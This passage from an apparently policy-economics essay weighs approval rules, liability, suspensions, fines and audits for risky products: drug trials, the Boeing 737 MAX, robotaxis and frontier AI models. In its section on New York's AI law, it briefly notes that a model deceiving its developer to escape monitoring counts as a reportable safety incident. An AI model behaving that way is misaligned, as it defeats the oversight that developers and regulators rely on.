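1. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers q, the probability that the product is good.
2. If q falls to a lower limit, the firm abandons the product. If q rises to an upper limit, the firm launches it.
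3. After the launch, evidence continues to arrive at no direct cost, but a bad product now does harm. If q falls to a third limit, the product leaves the market.

Without regulation, the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one. It therefore launches without testing and never withdraws.

Suppose a good product brings society $10m a year and a bad one costs it $30m. If we ignore the value of further evidence, society should keep the product on sale only while q, the probability that it is good, is above 75%, because 0.75 × $10m = 0.25 × $30m. The best threshold is somewhat lower, since continued sales produce information.

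Suppose the firm earns only $4m of the $10m because the rest goes to customers and other people. If it must bear the whole $30m loss from a bad product, its break-even is 88%, so it withdraws too readily. Reducing damages so that it loses only $12m brings the break-even back to 75%, because the firm then receives 40% of the gain and bears 40% of the loss. But it still pays the full cost of testing for 40% of the benefit, so it gives up on promising products too early and launches the others with too little evidence.

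A firm loses less when it is ordered to withdraw a bad product than when it must pay damages high enough to make it withdraw at the same point. Testing is therefore more worthwhile to the firm under a withdrawal order, and the firm gives up less easily.

When a product needs approval, the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal, and the firm decides only when to stop testing. A firm that captures most of a product's benefits will test doubtful products for too long, because it won't pay for the harm they cause. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then impose some liability. If most of the benefits go to others, the firm stops testing too soon, and the regulator should drop liability and relax its standards.

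This case for lenient approval applies poorly to robotaxis. In the model, testing costs money but injures nobody, and the firm has no rivals. A company that tests on public roads while competing with others has more reason to hurry, and it causes some of the harm before approval.

The right balance also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision on an activity that is costly to undo and whose harm becomes known only once it begins. A regulator has little reason to promise this to a robotaxi company, which can take its cars off the road in a day. Later review would achieve little for an AI model whose files anyone can copy, so the regulator has to rely mostly on the initial approval.

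### Drug trials

The market for new medicines is close to one in which nobody sells a product before it is proven. Henry and colleagues cite an average of 12 years from preclinical testing (in laboratories and animals) to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Medical devices take three to seven years.

Waiting for a drug to be approved is expensive. In 2016 the economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated that an approved drug costs about $2.6bn on average, including the cost of failed drugs. Nearly half of that was the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Other researchers' estimates are much lower, but still many hundreds of millions of dollars.

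Drug companies find long trials worthwhile, for reasons that mostly don't apply to robotaxis. A patent keeps copies off the market for years after approval, so a successful drug can earn enough to justify the long wait. Rivals with similar drugs have to pass the same kind of trials. Customers also pay for proof that a drug works, since doctors and insurers have little use for a pill that may not. A robotaxi passenger can tell after one ride that the car works, and will probably pay the same fare whether or not the company has shown that the car rarely kills pedestrians.

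Drug companies still hurt people while they learn. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after taking TGN1412, an experimental drug that had seemed safe in animals. Staff had given it to them a few minutes apart, so all six had received it before the danger was clear. European regulators later recommended giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the next. This precaution adds very little time to a 12-year programme, and it could have spared five of the six.

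Approval does not reduce *a* to zero, even in one of the most tightly regulated industries, but it limits early harm to a small number of people who have agreed to take part. Developers running a road test can also limit how many people they expose, but they can't get consent from everyone who crosses the street.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also need approval before their planes can carry passengers, but getting it takes much less time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, according to Henry and colleagues. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the industry. A 2015 government audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

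Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, Boeing began preparing a software fix while the planes kept flying, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready. Boeing was in effect relying on repair after release for a fault that could kill everyone on board.

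American regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months. As with Cruise, losing permission to operate cost Boeing far more than damages did. By January 2020 the company expected the crisis to cost it more than $18bn, whereas Henry and colleagues cite litigation estimates of around $1bn.

The prospect of such a loss didn't make Boeing careful enough. A company that thinks a crash is very unlikely will give little weight to what one would cost. Boeing was also in a hurry, because its rival Airbus had already sold many of its more efficient A320neo planes. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down the new software. Airlines were paying for a certified plane, early delivery and cheap training. When a manufacturer has this much to gain, approval protects people only if the regulator can check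 the evidence independently.

### State fines and audits for AI developers

New York's law on frontier AI models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can fine developers with annual revenue above $500m (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

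Such a developer takes in at least $41.7m a month, so the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue. A month is worth less to the developer than its revenue, because serving customers costs money. But even if a month is worth only $20m, as for the robotaxi company, the fine equals the value of only a day and a half.

The law penalises developers for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking their own safety framework, but it does not fine them for causing an accident. If each of the robotaxi company's four accidents also involved a violation and brought the maximum fine, the fines would total $10m. The company's costs would rise from $38m to $48m, still far below the $120m it gains.

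New York originally set the maximums at $10m and $30m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under those maximums, four violations could have cost $100m, bringing the total to $138m, and the company would have waited. The governor pressed for lower penalties, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most qualifying incidents involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1bn in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke this. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident would probably not count. The law gives victims no new right to sue, so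 it leaves s unchanged.

Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

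The auditor checks whether the developer follows a safety framework that the developer wrote itself, so a company could pass every audit with a framework that permits a good deal of risk. Published audits could still raise r if they drive customers away or give courts evidence. They would also help rivals see whether a company is keeping its promises, which the White House Accord doesn't ensure. Illinois's fines are the same as New York's, and a developer that operates without filing a required disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

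### Federal review before release

The federal government has already affected release dates, although its review system is formally voluntary. President Trump created the system in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Security agencies are to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft (*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

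The government used other powers within weeks. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. At $20m a month, those 19 days would cost about $12.5m, far more than New York's first fine. Later in June, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration.

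A 30-day review delays a developer by up to a month if it is added to the developer's own testing. The disadvantage is much smaller if every rival has to wait as long. But a delay encourages caution only if developers know which precautions would shorten or prevent it. The government had still not published the framework in October 2026, and Conner reports that it was unclear even which models it covered. A company that can't tell what the government wants may treat the delay as bad luck and leave its practices unchanged.

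### Authorising self-driving cars in California and the United Kingdom

California's rules are closer to pre-market approval, because a company earns no fares during testing. It still has reason to test on the road, to gain experience and complete the required mileage. *When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) cites a figure showing that permit holders in California had driven more than four million test miles by January 2025. The paper describes people who encounter these cars as part of an experiment that may endanger their lives. At the rate for human drivers, four million miles would result in roughly three reported injuries.

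California influences the decision rule mainly through its power to suspend, which raises r. A company can lose income there even if its violations hurt nobody, as Waymo's freeway ban showed.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer target. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The company behind the car is legally responsible for how it drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime, which would make it riskier for a company to report a crash the way Cruise did.

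This system is mostly untested. In 2025 the government said it expected to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Companies can already test unfinished cars on British roads with a safety driver, so the act doesn't require them to learn without accidents.

### Objections to approval

Approval can protect large companies from smaller competitors because its cost is fixed. If approval costs $50m, it takes 5% of the value of a $1bn business and half the value of a $100m one. Secret rules put small companies at a further disadvantage. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House showed its AI framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication. Publishing the rules would remove the disadvantage caused by secrecy,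 but small companies would still face the fixed cost.

New York and Illinois avoid some of the cost by applying their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500m in revenue. But a poor start-up can also build a dangerous system, and it has less to lose from an accident. A restricted trial may suit small companies better, because it costs less than full proof of safety. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted such trials since Britain's began in 2015. In their model, even small trials can be informative. If the chance of learning something useful rises with the square root of the number of users, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of success.

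Strict rules can also move testing elsewhere. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for a test permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no application, and one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg there 15 months later. California's rule protected Californians but may have done little to reduce the total danger. Stratfor similarly warns that American limits on AI releases could help Chinese rivals. Rules on sales are harder to escape than rules on testing, because a company that wants Californian passengers has to meet California's conditions wherever it tested its cars.

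The most serious objection is that approval delays products that would save lives. Huddleston and Skorup's *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites a model in which a 10% delay in deploying self-driving cars leads to about 34,000 more deaths over 30 years. That is more than 1,100 a year, far more than any test fleet is likely to kill. The model comes from their colleagues at the Mercatus Center, which favours light regulation, and it assumes that self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers and are widely adopted.

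The estimate is a good argument against requiring near-perfection, but a weaker one against cheap precautions such as a second operator in Uber's cars. An approval rule that starts with such precautions and allows more exposure as the evidence improves would avoid much of the delay that worries Huddleston and Skorup.

### Conditions and evidence

| Condition | Term it changes | Strength of the evidence |
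|---|---|---|
| No sales before proof | Removes the part of b × m that comes from selling early | Strong that companies will wait, from drugs and aircraft. Weaker that people stay safe, given trial injuries and the 737 MAX |
| A common rule for all rivals | Lowers b | Weak to moderate. Several models agree on the direction, but the size depends on their assumptions |
| Suspension after an accident or violation | Raises r | Moderate. Suspensions were very costly for Cruise and Boeing, but the cases are few and had other causes too |
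| Full liability, with money set aside | Raises s to 1 | Moderate that liability changes behaviour, but studies disagree on whether it helps or harms innovation |
| Buyers who can observe safety | Raises r | Moderate in theory when buyers bear the risk, weak when the victims are outsiders |
| Cheaper substitutes for exposure | Lowers m, and usually a | Moderate for known hazards, weak for hazards nobody has thought of |
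| New York's fines and Illinois's audits | Raise r slightly | Weak. The fines are small and the audits don't start until 2028 |
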